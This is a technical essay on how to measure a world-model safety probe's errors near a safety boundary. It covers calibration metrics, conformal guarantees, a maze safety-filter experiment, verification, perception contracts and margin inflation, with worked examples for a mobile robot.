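A car closing on a missed vehicle at 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, needs to brake at only 1.1 m/s² if the vehicle is 50 m away, but at 4.2 m/s² if it is 15 m away. The second figure is above Kaul and colleagues' threshold of 4 m/s² for a critical miss. They score a missed object by the hardest braking it would require and a phantom object by the total speed the car would lose to unnecessary braking.

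On two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for critical errors. On one dataset, the scores also reversed the ranking of two detectors based on their number of phantom cars. The detector with more phantom cars (40,172 against 36,239) would have caused a third less unnecessary braking, because its phantom cars required less braking on average.

The calculation ignores lanes, so it still counts too many errors as critical. On the same dataset, about 90% of the missed cars with a critical score were outside the car's path, many of them more than 20 m to the side. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find errors that deserve a closer look, not to certify that a system is safe.

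A researcher can test a probe in the same way by grouping states by the braking needed to stay outside the boundary. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the mobile robot moving at 0.5 m/s needs to brake at 0.8 m/s² if it is 20 cm from the boundary, which is within its limit of 1 m/s². At 10 cm it would need 2.5 m/s², more than it can achieve. If it were moving at only 0.2 m/s, it would need just 0.25 m/s² at 10 cm, so the same misreading would be much less serious.

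## Does calibrating the probe's confidence solve the problem?

Many probes return a probability rather than a plain "safe" or "unsafe". Such a probe is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 84% of the states it rates 84% likely to be safe should be safe. A planner can use calibrated probabilities to judge how far to trust each answer, but calibration doesn't make the answers more accurate.

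The mobile robot's regression probe is easy to convert into a calibrated one. Its errors are Gaussian with σ = 5 cm and the test distances are spread evenly, so

P(safe | m̂) = Φ(m̂/σ).

After calibration, a probe reading of 0.30 m gives a 50% probability that the state is safe, 0.35 m gives 84%, and 0.42 m gives 99.2%. These probabilities are correct for this test set. But if the robot treats every state above 50% as safe, it classifies states the same way as before. It is still wrong in 31.6% of states within 5 cm of the boundary, and half the time at the boundary itself.

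Calibration lets the planner identify doubtful answers. It can then slow down, take another image, or require a 99% probability. Here, that requirement means a reading of at least 0.42 m, which adds a safety margin. The probabilities depend on the mix of states in the test set, as does any error rate grouped by the probe's reading, so the probe needs recalibrating when that mix changes.

### Expected calibration error

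The usual measure of calibration groups test states into bins by the probe's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define the expected calibration error, ECE, as

ECE = Σ (|B|/n) · |acc(B) − conf(B)|,

where the sum runs over the bins, |B|/n is the share of the n test states in bin B, acc(B) is the share of correct answers in the bin, and conf(B) is the average confidence there.

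Because the bins are weighted by size, a serious fault in a small group barely registers. Suppose the robot's probe gives 95% confidence to the 2% of states within 5 cm of the boundary, where it is right only 68.4% of the time, and is perfectly calibrated everywhere else. Then

ECE = 0.02 × |0.684 − 0.95| = 0.0053,

or about 0.5%. Guo and colleagues found typical values of 4–10% in uncorrected image and text classifiers, so this probe would look excellent.

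High average accuracy almost guarantees a low ECE. If the robot's original probe assigned 100% confidence to every answer, all the states would fall into one bin with an accuracy of 99.2%, and the ECE would be 0.8%. Guo and colleagues noticed that their two best-calibrated datasets also had very low error rates. Relative to the error rate, the calibration error on these datasets was comparable to that on the others.

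For high-risk uses, they suggest the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. If the states near the boundary had their own bin, this error would be 27 percentage points for the faulty probe. But the bins group states by confidence, not by distance from the boundary. Suppose another 18% of test states, all far from the boundary, also get 95% confidence, and the probe is right on 98% of them. The combined bin then has an accuracy of 95%, and both measures fall to zero.

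Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this kind of cancellation. In their example, a calibrated classifier assigns a 60% cancer risk to a group of patients, but the group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. They use a known decomposition of a classifier's expected loss:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

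Calibration loss is the mismatch between scores and average frequencies. Grouping loss comes from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities. Irreducible loss remains even if the classifier outputs the true probability for every input. For a probe on a latent state, an engineer can reduce the calibration loss by relabelling the scores and the grouping loss by training a better probe. The irreducible loss arises when safe and unsafe states share the same latent state, so reducing it requires a better latent representation.

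Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss by splitting cases with similar scores into regions and comparing how often the outcome occurs in each region. They found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language models, notably on data that differed from the training data. In a simulator, the bands of signed distance can serve as the regions.

### Why one temperature cannot repair a local fault

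Temperature scaling is a popular way to correct overconfidence. The engineer divides the probe's raw score s by a single positive number T, the temperature, before converting it to a probability:

P(safe) = σ(s/T),

where σ is the squashing function used by *ContactGuard*'s probe, not the standard deviation. A temperature above 1 pulls every probability toward 50%. The engineer chooses T to minimise the log loss on held-out data, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

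Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective. It lowered one 100-class image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Later image models often need less correction. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that some of the newest were among the best calibrated. But dividing s by T never changes its sign, so with a cutoff of 50% the probe gives the same answers as before, including the same false-safe errors.

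A single temperature also cannot correct the faulty probe's confidence near the boundary without making the probe underconfident elsewhere. Suppose the probe has 99.9% confidence on the other 98% of states and is right on 99.9% of them. The temperature with the lowest log loss is about 1.19, which lowers the confidence near the boundary only from 95% to 92%. Lowering it to the correct 68.4% would require a temperature of 3.8, which would also reduce confidence in the distant states from 99.9% to 86% and raise the ECE from 0.5% to about 14%.

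Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove a related result for problems with many classes. Where two classes overlap, the correct probability of each may be 1/2, but a network that fits its training labels exactly is often nearly certain of one of them. With k classes, a high temperature moves the network's probabilities toward 1/k rather than toward 1/2 for each of the two plausible classes. As k grows, even the best temperature leaves such a network no better calibrated than random guessing. With only two classes, "safe" and "unsafe", 1/k is 1/2, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

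The paper's experiment with two overlapping Gaussian classes is closer to a probe's situation. After temperature scaling, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.04 when the classes were well separated and 0.47 when they almost coincided. The second result is weak evidence against temperature scaling, because the fitting procedure must have stopped far from the best temperature. A very high temperature would have given every case a probability of about 1/2 and a log loss of about ln 2 = 0.69, but the reported log loss was 4.30. In the same test, training on weighted averages of several examples and their labels kept the ECE at 0.10.

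More flexible corrections can fix miscalibration near the boundary if the scores there differ from those elsewhere. Isotonic regression, for example, fits a non-decreasing step function from scores to observed frequencies. But if states near the boundary and states far from it both score 95%, any correction based on the score alone will give them the same corrected score.

### Calibration for decisions with a cutoff

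Some calibration measures are designed for decisions that depend on a cutoff. Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, consider regression models that predict a whole distribution instead of a single value. The usual requirement, average calibration, is that the true value falls below the predicted 10% quantile in 10% of cases, and likewise for every other quantile. Here too, overconfidence in some states can be offset by underconfidence in others. If a probe's 90% intervals contain the true distance in only half of the states near the boundary but in 90.8% of the others, the overall share is still 90%.

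Suppose the robot drives on only if the predicted probability of being closer than 0.30 m is at most α. Threshold calibration requires the quantiles to be correct among the states that it accepts and, separately, among those that it refuses. If F is the predicted cumulative distribution for a state, the condition is

P(F(q) ≤ c | F(y₀) ≤ α) = c for every threshold y₀, cutoff α and level c.

Sahoo and colleagues prove that this is exactly what a user needs to correctly predict the average loss of any such cutoff rule, however heavily each kind of error is weighted. Their algorithm finds the combination of y₀ and α with the largest calibration error, splits the data there, and recalibrates each part with isotonic regression. It repeats these steps until the largest error is below a chosen tolerance.

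If the condition holds exactly, it also holds within every range of predicted risk, because the states in a range are those accepted at a looser cutoff minus those accepted at a stricter one. In practice the condition always has some tolerance, and the algorithm measures the error over all accepted states, most of which are far from the boundary, so a large error can remain in a thin band near it. Sahoo and colleagues also note that an accurate prediction of the average loss implies nothing about any individual decision.

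For classifier probes, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose the cutoff calibration error:

largest value of |E[(Y − f) · 1{f ∈ I}]| over all intervals I.

Here f is the predicted probability of "safe", Y is 1 for a safe state and 0 for an unsafe one, and 1{f ∈ I} selects the states whose prediction lies in the interval I. Relabelling the scores with an increasing function can reduce the average loss of a cutoff decision by at most twice this error. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that the largest possible reduction also bounds the error, so each quantity bounds the other up to a square.

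The cutoff error still weights the error in each interval by the share of states there. In the example with the faulty probe, the states near the boundary that it calls safe make up 1% of the test set. Their predicted probability is 95% and the true frequency is 68.4%, so they contribute 0.01 × 0.266, or 0.27 percentage points. The states near the boundary that it calls unsafe contribute the same amount with the opposite sign. The two contributions would cancel, so the worst interval contains only one of the groups. Rossellini and colleagues note that a cutoff error of δ guarantees only that the average error within an interval is at most δ divided by the share of states there. For this interval, that limit is 27 percentage points, which is the full size of the fault.

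An advantage of the cutoff error is that one can estimate it reliably from data without assumptions about the distribution. No method can guarantee a low ECE in that way unless its output is mostly limited to a finite set of values. With probability 1 − δ, the estimate of the cutoff error from n independent states is off by at most

(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √n.

For 10,000 states and 95% confidence, the bound is 22 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.27 points would take about 70 million states. The bound is conservative, and real estimates are probably much closer to the true value, but it can't rule out a fault of this size in a probe near the boundary.

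*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) derives how far to shift a decision cutoff when only a bound on the calibration error is known. It treats a bound on the expected calibration error as a weaker guarantee than a bound on the maximum calibration error.

### How conformal calibration works

Conformal calibration doesn't try to make the probabilities correct. It uses held-out errors to choose a threshold that keeps the failure rate below a chosen level α. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a common version called split conformal prediction. For the robot, only overestimates of the distance are dangerous, so a one-sided version is enough:

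1. Train the probe on one set of states, then freeze it.
2. For each of n held-out states, compute the overestimate e = q̂ − q.
3. Sort these values and take the one with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it κ.
4. For each new state, use q̂ − κ as a lower limit on the true distance.

With 999 held-out states and α = 1%, κ is the 990th smallest overestimate. For the robot's probe, that is about 11.6 cm.

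The guarantee relies on ranks. If the new state comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its overestimate is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so the overestimate exceeds κ with probability at most α. This holds even if the errors are not Gaussian or the probe is inaccurate, although an inaccurate probe will have a larger κ.

This guarantee, called marginal coverage, is an average over all states. An overall failure rate of 1% can hide a 50% failure rate in a band that contains 2% of states, since 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01. For a less extreme case, suppose the probe's errors have a standard deviation of 15 cm within 5 cm of the boundary and 5 cm elsewhere. Setting κ to about 12.5 cm gives a 1% failure rate overall, but the lower limit fails in 0.6% of the distant states and 20% of the states near the boundary.

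### Can the guarantee hold near the boundary?

A stronger guarantee, conditional coverage, would keep the failure rate below α for every possible input. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that no useful method can achieve this for all distributions. If inputs vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must return intervals of infinite average length at almost every input, because a finite sample contains almost no information about any single input. Unless we assume that nearby inputs behave alike, errors there could be of any size.

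Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker goal, a failure rate of at most α in every group that contains at least a share δ of the states. A crude way to achieve this is to lower the overall failure rate to αδ. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% in every group with at least 2% of the states, the overall rate has to be 0.02%. The robot's κ would then rise from 11.6 to 17.7 cm, even with equal errors everywhere, and calculating it would require at least 4,999 held-out states. Barber and colleagues prove that no method with this guarantee for all distributions can do essentially better.

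The impossibility results concern arbitrary groups, so one way to avoid them is to choose the groups in advance. (*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists other relaxed versions of the goal.) Group-wise calibration, or Mondrian conformal prediction, calculates a separate κ for each group. For a failure rate of 1%, each group needs at least 99 held-out states. Getting that many in a band that contains 2% of states takes about 5,000 evenly drawn states.

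Group-wise calibration doesn't allow the groups to overlap. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, remove this restriction by letting the threshold vary with the input. In the simplest case, it is a sum of adjustable terms, one for each group that the input belongs to. In a group G, the success rate of the resulting intervals is at least 1 − α and at most

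1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) · P(G)).

With four groups and 10,000 held-out states, the last term is 2 percentage points for a group containing 2% of the states. The lower limit matters for safety and holds for any sample size. The upper limit only concerns whether the intervals are wider than necessary, and it is uninformative for a 99% target because it would exceed 100%. A randomised version of the method reaches the target exactly.

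The method can also protect against certain changes in how often the robot encounters different inputs. Gibbs and colleagues let the user specify a family of reweightings, such as ones that make readings near 0.30 m more common, as a planner might. The guarantee then holds under each reweighting, as long as the relationship between the inputs and the true distance stays the same.

All of these groups have to be recognisable from the input while the robot is running, so they can be defined using the probe's reading but not the true distance. If the probe badly overestimates the distance to a nearby obstacle, the state ends up in the wrong group.

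An engineer who uses a single accept-or-refuse threshold can avoid this problem by calibrating only on unsafe states, or only on unsafe states within 5 cm of the boundary. A new state from the same group then passes as safe with probability at most α. The robot doesn't need to know which group its state belongs to, because the same threshold applies everywhere, but it will refuse more safe states.

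### A filter that met its target but missed the block

A maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, shows how an average guarantee can hold while one kind of danger goes undetected much more often. A planner steers a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze, with a block in one of seven places in each episode. The encoders receive two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so information about the block comes only from the images.

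An action is five pushes on the ball. It counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. When the filter rejects an action, it brakes the ball instead. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and 16.8% of the recorded actions were hazards.

Mootz and colleagues compared three latent states:

- The planner latent comes from a world model trained without safety labels.
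- The jointly trained latent comes from the same kind of world model with an additional loss for predicting the safety label.
- The safety latent comes from a separate, smaller encoder trained only on safety labels. The planner continues to use the original world model.

To measure how well each latent state separates safe actions from hazards, the analysis divides the latent states into 100 clusters and the actions into nine bins. Each combination of a cluster and a bin is a cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse all of these safe actions, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions it can refuse.

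It was 96–97% for the planner latent, 94–96% for the jointly trained latent and 44–46% for the safety latent. These figures depend on cell size. With 200 clusters instead of 100, they fell to 84–86%, 78–81% and 37%.

The actual filters used a small classifier that can make different decisions within a cell. Mootz and colleagues set its threshold by conformal calibration, aiming to accept at most 2% of hazards. They drew one hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes, to avoid treating hazards from the same episode as independent, and set the threshold at the 11th lowest danger score. They repeated the draw 200 times and averaged the results.

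| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |

All three filters met the 2% target to within sampling error, but the planner-latent filter accepted 15.3% of the hazards that existed only because of the block. It accepted just 1.8% of hazards overall because most involved only the walls, and the filter can reject those using the ball's position and velocity. Given these two rates, the block caused at most about 12% of all hazards.

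The 600 scene pairs show why this happened. The two scenes in each pair differ only in the block's position, which makes the same action a hazard in one and safe in the other. The encoder had dropped the block, though the images showed it, so the planner latent barely changed between the two scenes. The median distance between their latents was about a hundred-thousandth of the median distance between hazard scenes from different pairs. The planner latent's filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116.

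Calibrating separately on the block's hazards would lower their acceptance rate to 2%, even with the planner latent. But the two scenes in a pair get almost the same score, so the filter couldn't refuse the dangerous action without also refusing the safe one.

In a test with the planner, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals without a filter, but 11% of all episodes ended in a collision with the block and 37% in a collision with a wall. With the planner-latent filter, block collisions fell to 3% and wall collisions to 1%, but the ball reached only 39% of the goals. With the safety-latent filter, the ball again reached 72% of the goals, with block collisions at 1% and wall collisions at 6%. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover these runs, because the calibration used random actions instead of the planner's.

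The refusal rates also depend on how well each classifier learned. At the same target, a reference classifier given the full physical state, including the block's position, refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the classifier using the safety latent. Since the reference classifier had all the relevant information, some of the refusals must come from the classifier itself. The comparison also covers only one environment and one world model, with a single training run each for the planner latent and the jointly trained latent. Mootz and colleagues grouped the hazards by cause, not by distance. The rise from 1.8% to 15.3% therefore shows that an average guarantee can hide a higher error rate for some hazards, but it doesn't show how large the error would be close to a distance threshold.

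## When is the average the right number, and when is the worst case?

The right way to summarise a probe's errors depends on the claim being made. An average is enough for choosing between two probes. To predict how often the robot will misjudge an obstacle, an engineer needs the error rate near the safety threshold. A proof requires a limit that no error ever exceeds, which testing alone cannot establish.

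### Five summaries of the same errors

The next table applies five measures to the mobile robot's original probe, whose errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 cm.

| Measure | Value | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE and average accuracy | 5 cm and 99.2% | One probe is better than another on the same test set |
| Error rate within 5 cm of the boundary | 31.6% | Wrong answers will occur about this often in use |
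| 99th percentile of the overestimate | 11.6 cm | At most 1% of readings are too high by more than this |
| Mean of the largest 1% of overestimates | 13.3 cm | The rare failures are about this bad |
| Supremum of the overestimate | No finite value | No reading is ever too high by more than this |

An engineer can estimate how often the probe will be wrong by multiplying its error rate in each band by the time the robot spends there. Suppose the robot takes ten readings a second, and in 0.5% of them an obstacle is up to 5 cm inside the limit. The probe would then misclassify about 57 of these 180 readings an hour as safe.

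The 99th percentile supports a probabilistic guarantee, which conformal calibration can provide even if the errors are not Gaussian. But a percentile doesn't measure how large the errors beyond it are. Two probes could both have a 99th percentile of 11.6 cm, while the errors above it are around 12 cm for one and around 2 m for the other. The mean of the largest 1% of errors, known in finance as conditional value at risk, would distinguish the two probes.

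The supremum is the smallest number that no error in a region exceeds. A Gaussian error has no upper limit, so the idealised probe has no finite supremum. A real probe on a bounded set of images usually has a finite one, but it may be large and hard to find.

The same choice between the average and the worst case arises when limiting a planner's risk. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that a plan can stay within a limit on expected cost and still allow a rare catastrophe. Limits can also apply to the probability of a violation, the average severity of the worst cases, or every case in a defined set, and each kind of limit rules out different plans.

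### What averages do well

Average error can be estimated precisely from fewer test states than extreme errors can. With 10,000 test states, the 95% confidence interval for the robot's RMSE is about ±0.07 cm, compared with ±0.4 cm for the 99th percentile. The largest overestimate tends to grow as more states are tested, and is typically about 12 cm among 100 states, 19 cm among 10,000 and 24 cm among a million.

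If the errors have the same known distribution at every distance, the RMSE also determines the error rate near the boundary, so a separate boundary test would add no information.

Shrinkage, scarce training examples and mixed fibers can break that condition. An engineer can check it by comparing the bias and RMSE near the boundary with those of the whole test set. Even with only 200 independent states near the boundary, the engineer can estimate the local RMSE to within about 0.5 cm, which is enough to distinguish an RMSE of 7 cm from one of 5 cm.

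A good average probe score is weaker evidence about how well a world model will control a robot. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, trained several variants of *LeWorldModel* on the block-pushing task Push-T. Four of them had nearly identical scores from linear probes. The R² for the physical state was 0.89 or 0.90, and the scores for two kinds of action probe also differed by no more than 0.03. Yet the four models completed the task in 49.3%, 64.0%, 71.3% and 92.7% of attempts. (A fifth variant, trained without the term that spreads out the latent states, had a negative R² and a success rate of 2%, so the probes did detect a complete failure.)

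The planner in these tests searches for actions whose predicted final latent state is closest to the latent state of a goal image, and it doesn't use a probe. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute the gap in success to the geometry of this planning objective. Distances between latent states may rank plans badly even when the latent state contains the block's position.

To test this, they ranked 64 random plans by latent distance and by true distance from the goal for each of 30 start-goal pairs. The average rank correlation was 0.28 for the plain model and 0.41–0.42 for the other three. Differences in correlation can explain only part of the gap in success rates, because the models with 64.0% and 92.7% success had almost the same correlation.

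Each variant also had only one training run of one pass through the data. After ten passes, the best variant succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 96% for the original *LeWorldModel*. The experiment shows that average probe scores can fail to rank world models by how well they work for control. It doesn't show that errors gather at a boundary, because Wang and colleagues set no safety threshold and did not group the probes' errors by distance.

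### Is a 2 cm error harmful?

Measuring errors at the boundary can make trivial mistakes look serious. If an obstacle is at 0.29 m and the probe reads 0.31 m, the probe wrongly counts the distance as safe, but the robot is in hardly more danger than it would be at 0.31 m. In the running example, 42% of the false-safe errors occur when the obstacle is less than 2 cm inside the limit, and 98% when it is less than 10 cm inside.

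Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about whole systems in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*. Because a vehicle's position changes smoothly, an analysis of the complete system can tolerate an occasional misclassification that would count as a failure if the network were examined alone.

How much a small error matters depends on why the designer chose 0.30 m. Suppose the robot is in danger only below 0.20 m, and the designer added 10 cm to allow for sensing errors. A false-safe answer then matters only if the obstacle is more than 10 cm inside the limit. Such errors occur in about 1 in 12,000 test states, whereas false-safe errors of any kind occur in about 1 in 250. But if the 10 cm already allows for slippery floors or worn brakes, it can't also cover the probe's errors.

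A small error is serious if the boundary marks contact or the last state from which the robot can recover. At 0.5 m/s, the robot needs 17.5 cm to stop. If it starts braking 2 cm too late, it reaches the obstacle at

√(2 × 1 m/s² × 0.02 m) = 0.2 m/s,

which is 40% of its original speed. For a block about to tip over, a similarly small error can decide whether the robot steadies it or lets it fall.

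Even a harmless false-safe error invalidates a proof that treats the predicate as exact, because the proof assumes that the probe never overestimates the true distance. If the engineer could show that the probe never overestimates by more than 2 cm, the proof would work with a threshold of 0.32 m, but it is difficult to show that this bound holds in every case.

### Why tests cannot establish a worst case

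Suppose the probe's error stays below 5 cm in 10,000 independent tests. We can then be 95% confident that larger errors occur in less than 0.03% of the states the tests were drawn from. But the tests don't rule out larger errors or limit their size. A second probe could give the same readings in all 10,000 tests and still read 3 m in an untested state where an obstacle is touching the robot.

An assumption about how quickly the error can change closes this gap. Suppose every state is within a distance η of a tested one, and the probe's error changes by at most L centimetres for each centimetre between states. Then

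largest error anywhere ≤ largest error in the tests + L·η.

If the robot's distance is the only thing that varies and it is tested at every centimetre, every distance is within η = 0.5 cm of a tested one. If the largest error in the tests is 5 cm and the Lipschitz constant L is 2, no error exceeds 6 cm. L has to come from an analysis of the camera, encoder and probe. Samples cannot establish it, because the error might change faster between them. In their own analysis, Wang and colleagues decline to estimate such constants from held-out pairs or to infer a limit on every prediction from a low average loss.

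Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, apply the same reasoning to a network that estimates a camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation, from an image of a known flat object such as a stop sign. Their bound is

largest error ≤ (δ + η)(L_d·L_e + 1) + ε,

where ε is the largest error on a grid of test poses and η is the grid spacing. L_d is the Lipschitz constant of the process that turns a pose into an image, and L_e is that of the network that turns the image back into a pose. The remaining term, δ, is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image, so it limits the size of a fiber.

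The guarantee applies to a bounded set of poses from which the whole object is visible. A further term allows for a limited number of corrupted pixels, which may be clustered. A guarantee that assumes independent pixel errors, by contrast, can fail when the noise is correlated.

Two steps are weaker than the word "guarantee" suggests. Santa Cruz and colleagues estimated δ from a sample of poses, which may not include the worst pair. Their images also contain only black and white pixels, which flip abruptly as the camera moves. The image as a function of pose therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the formula needs an extra term for the jumps. A finer grid also requires many more tests, because a pose has six coordinates and halving the spacing multiplies the number of test poses by 64.

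### What network verification can establish

Neural-network verification calculates limits on a network's output for a whole region of inputs at once. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, were the first to use it to bound a network's error for every input of interest. Their network estimates a camera's sideways offset and viewing angle from an image of a road. The method has four steps:

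1. Divide the possible offsets and angles into small tiles.
2. For each tile, calculate a set of images that includes everything the camera could see from there.
3. Use a verifier to find the lowest and highest outputs that the network can produce for those images.
4. Compare these outputs with the true values in the tile.

If the true value in a tile lies between l and u, and the output between l′ and u′, the error there is at most

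max(u′ − l, u − l′).

For a tile with true distances from 0.30 to 0.31 m and outputs from 0.28 to 0.33 m, the error is at most 3 cm. The largest of these limits over all tiles applies everywhere. The limits for individual tiles also show where accuracy is worst, so the same calculation could give a worst-case error for a boundary band.

Yang and Rinard used 32 × 32 greyscale images in which only two variables changed, the offset (roughly ±2 m) and the angle (±60°). Each additional variable multiplies the number of tiles. The encoder in Wang and colleagues' experiments takes 224 × 224 images, which have 49 times as many pixels, and a robot's surroundings vary in far more than two ways.

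The calculation also requires a mathematical description of how the world produces images. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a decoder that turns a description of a scene into an image, so the verifier can search over scenes. If the verifier cannot prove that the network is correct, it generally returns a scene where the network fails. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) calculates bounds on all the images a camera could capture across a continuous range of positions. It handles scenes made of more than 750,000 small coloured blobs, a common way to reconstruct real places from photographs. Methods like this are making it feasible to verify networks on realistic images, but the proof applies to the reconstruction, and the real place may differ.

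### Perception contracts

When a perception system is too complex to verify, engineers can instead work out how accurate it needs to be. A perception contract assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable readings. It has to meet two conditions:

- Correctness: the system stays safe as long as every reading lies in M(x).
- Conformance: the real perception system always gives a reading in M(x).

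Hsieh and colleagues developed an early contract of this kind for a simulated car that uses a neural network to stay in its lane. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into regions and fitted a linear formula for the network's typical reading in each one. They then calculated how far a reading could be from the typical one without the steering program letting the car leave a chosen set of safe states. The program checker CBMC can then verify the steering code and a model of the car's motion against every reading the contract allows.

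The contract addresses the objection about harmless errors because it shows how large an error the controller can tolerate in each region. It also separates correctness, which the engineer can prove mathematically, from conformance, which has to be tested. Hsieh and colleagues measured conformance by sampling. In some conditions, more than 90% of the network's readings met the contract, but in others the match was poor. They warn against treating this share as the probability that the car is safe, because the samples may not resemble the states and conditions that the car will meet.

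Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, applied the idea to a simulated aircraft landing by camera. The aircraft begins its approach 2.3 km from the touchdown point, and its state consists of three position coordinates, yaw, pitch and speed. A neural network finds landmarks on the runway, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's pose. The team considered this pipeline far beyond what network verification could handle.

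Their algorithm fits a contract to sampled readings, then calculates every state the aircraft could reach if its readings stayed within the contract. If some of those states fall outside the permitted approach path, the algorithm subdivides the starting positions and removes the lighting conditions in which perception is least accurate. After 12 rounds, all the reachable states were inside the path. The excluded conditions included glare from a low sun. When the team simulated ten landings in excluded conditions, the aircraft left the path in eight of them.

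About 40,000 samples went into the contract, and 92.4% of the readings met it. For n independent samples, the true share is, with probability 1 − δ, at least

measured share − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With δ = 0.1%, the correction is 0.9 percentage points. The true share is therefore at least 91.5% for the distribution the team sampled, but the proof requires 100%.

The team also simulated 30 landings in the permitted conditions, and all 30 stayed inside the required path. One left the calculated set of reachable states, which was possible because 1.4% of the readings broke the contract. Those readings did no visible harm, which supports the view that many perception errors are harmless. But 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence, so the tests are much weaker evidence of safety than the proof would be if its condition held.

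Incomplete conformance may have mattered more in a study of cruise control, *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026). The study used a contract in reverse, with a second network estimating which true states could have produced each reading and the car acting on the most dangerous of them. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of 45 simulated scenarios in which the original system had violated the safety condition. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 to states that the learned contract did not cover.

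Formal guarantees for controllers also depend on a valid limit on perception error. *VISION-SLS* (2026) plans a route and a controller together and kept a simulated racing car safe in every test, but its guarantee holds only if the perception error stays within the limit it is given.

### From one reading to a whole journey

A robot may use thousands of readings on one journey, so an error rate that looks small for a single reading can be large for the whole trip. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a false-safe error, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is

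1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%.

To keep that chance below 1%, the error rate per step has to be about 1 in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 300,000 independent test states with no errors. The chance of error that a conformal guarantee allows for one reading compounds over repeated readings in the same way.

In the landing experiment, each run had about 1,000 readings, and 1.4% of all readings broke the contract. If these violations were independent, the chance that every reading in a run met the contract would be about one in a million.

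However, consecutive readings are rarely independent. Suppose the probe's errors come in blocks of ten steps, with the answers in each block either all right or all wrong, and the error rate per step is still 0.1%. A journey of 1,000 steps then has 100 independent blocks, and the probability of at least one error is 9.5%, down from 63% when every step is independent. If the whole journey were a single block, the probability would be 0.1%. The average number of false-safe errors is one per journey in all three cases, but correlation concentrates them in fewer journeys.

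Errors are more dangerous when they are consecutive. A robot that brakes as soon as it gets a correct reading may still stop in time after one wrong reading, but at ten readings a second, ten wrong ones in a row would keep it driving toward the obstacle for a second, or half a metre at 0.5 m/s.

Suppose errors occur on 0.1% of steps, and an accident requires three in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of an accident in 1,000 steps is about one in a million. If they come in blocks of ten, the chance is 9.5%, because every block of errors is long enough to cause an accident. The error rate per step is the same in both cases, so tests should also record how long errors last.

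## How far can a wider margin compensate, and what does it cost?

An engineer who cannot make a probe more accurate can still make the safety rule stricter, which is called margin inflation. If a robot must stay 0.30 m from obstacles, it could treat a state as safe only when the probe reads at least 0.40 m. The added 10 cm is the margin κ. A few extra centimetres prevent most false-safe errors when the probe's errors are small, but large errors can require a margin so wide that the robot rejects most of the actions it could safely take.

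### The inflation rule

With a margin κ, a state counts as safe only if q̂ ≥ τ + κ. If the probe never overestimates the distance in an unsafe state by more than κ, then every state that passes is safe. This is because an unsafe state has q < τ, so it could pass only if the overestimate q̂ − q were larger than κ.

Only overestimates in unsafe states matter for the margin, so an engineer who sets κ to the largest error in the whole test set may make the margin much wider than the robot needs.

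Among unsafe states, a given overestimate is less likely to cause a false-safe error when the obstacle is closer. With an obstacle at 0.10 m, the probe can read 0.19 m too high and still classify the state as unsafe with no margin. To prevent every false-safe error, τ + κ only has to exceed the probe's highest reading for any unsafe state.

Metrology, the science of measurement, has the same rule. The guide JCGM 106:2012 calls the added margin a guard band. For example, a factory that must deliver shafts at least 10 mm thick might ship only those that measure 10.02 mm or more. The chance that a shaft below 10 mm passes is called the consumer's risk and corresponds to a false-safe error. The producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a good shaft, corresponds to a false-unsafe error. With a given instrument, a wider guard band lowers the consumer's risk and raises the producer's. A common choice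 is a guard band of twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement, which lets through 2.3% of items exactly at the limit if the errors are Gaussian.

### The cost for the mobile robot

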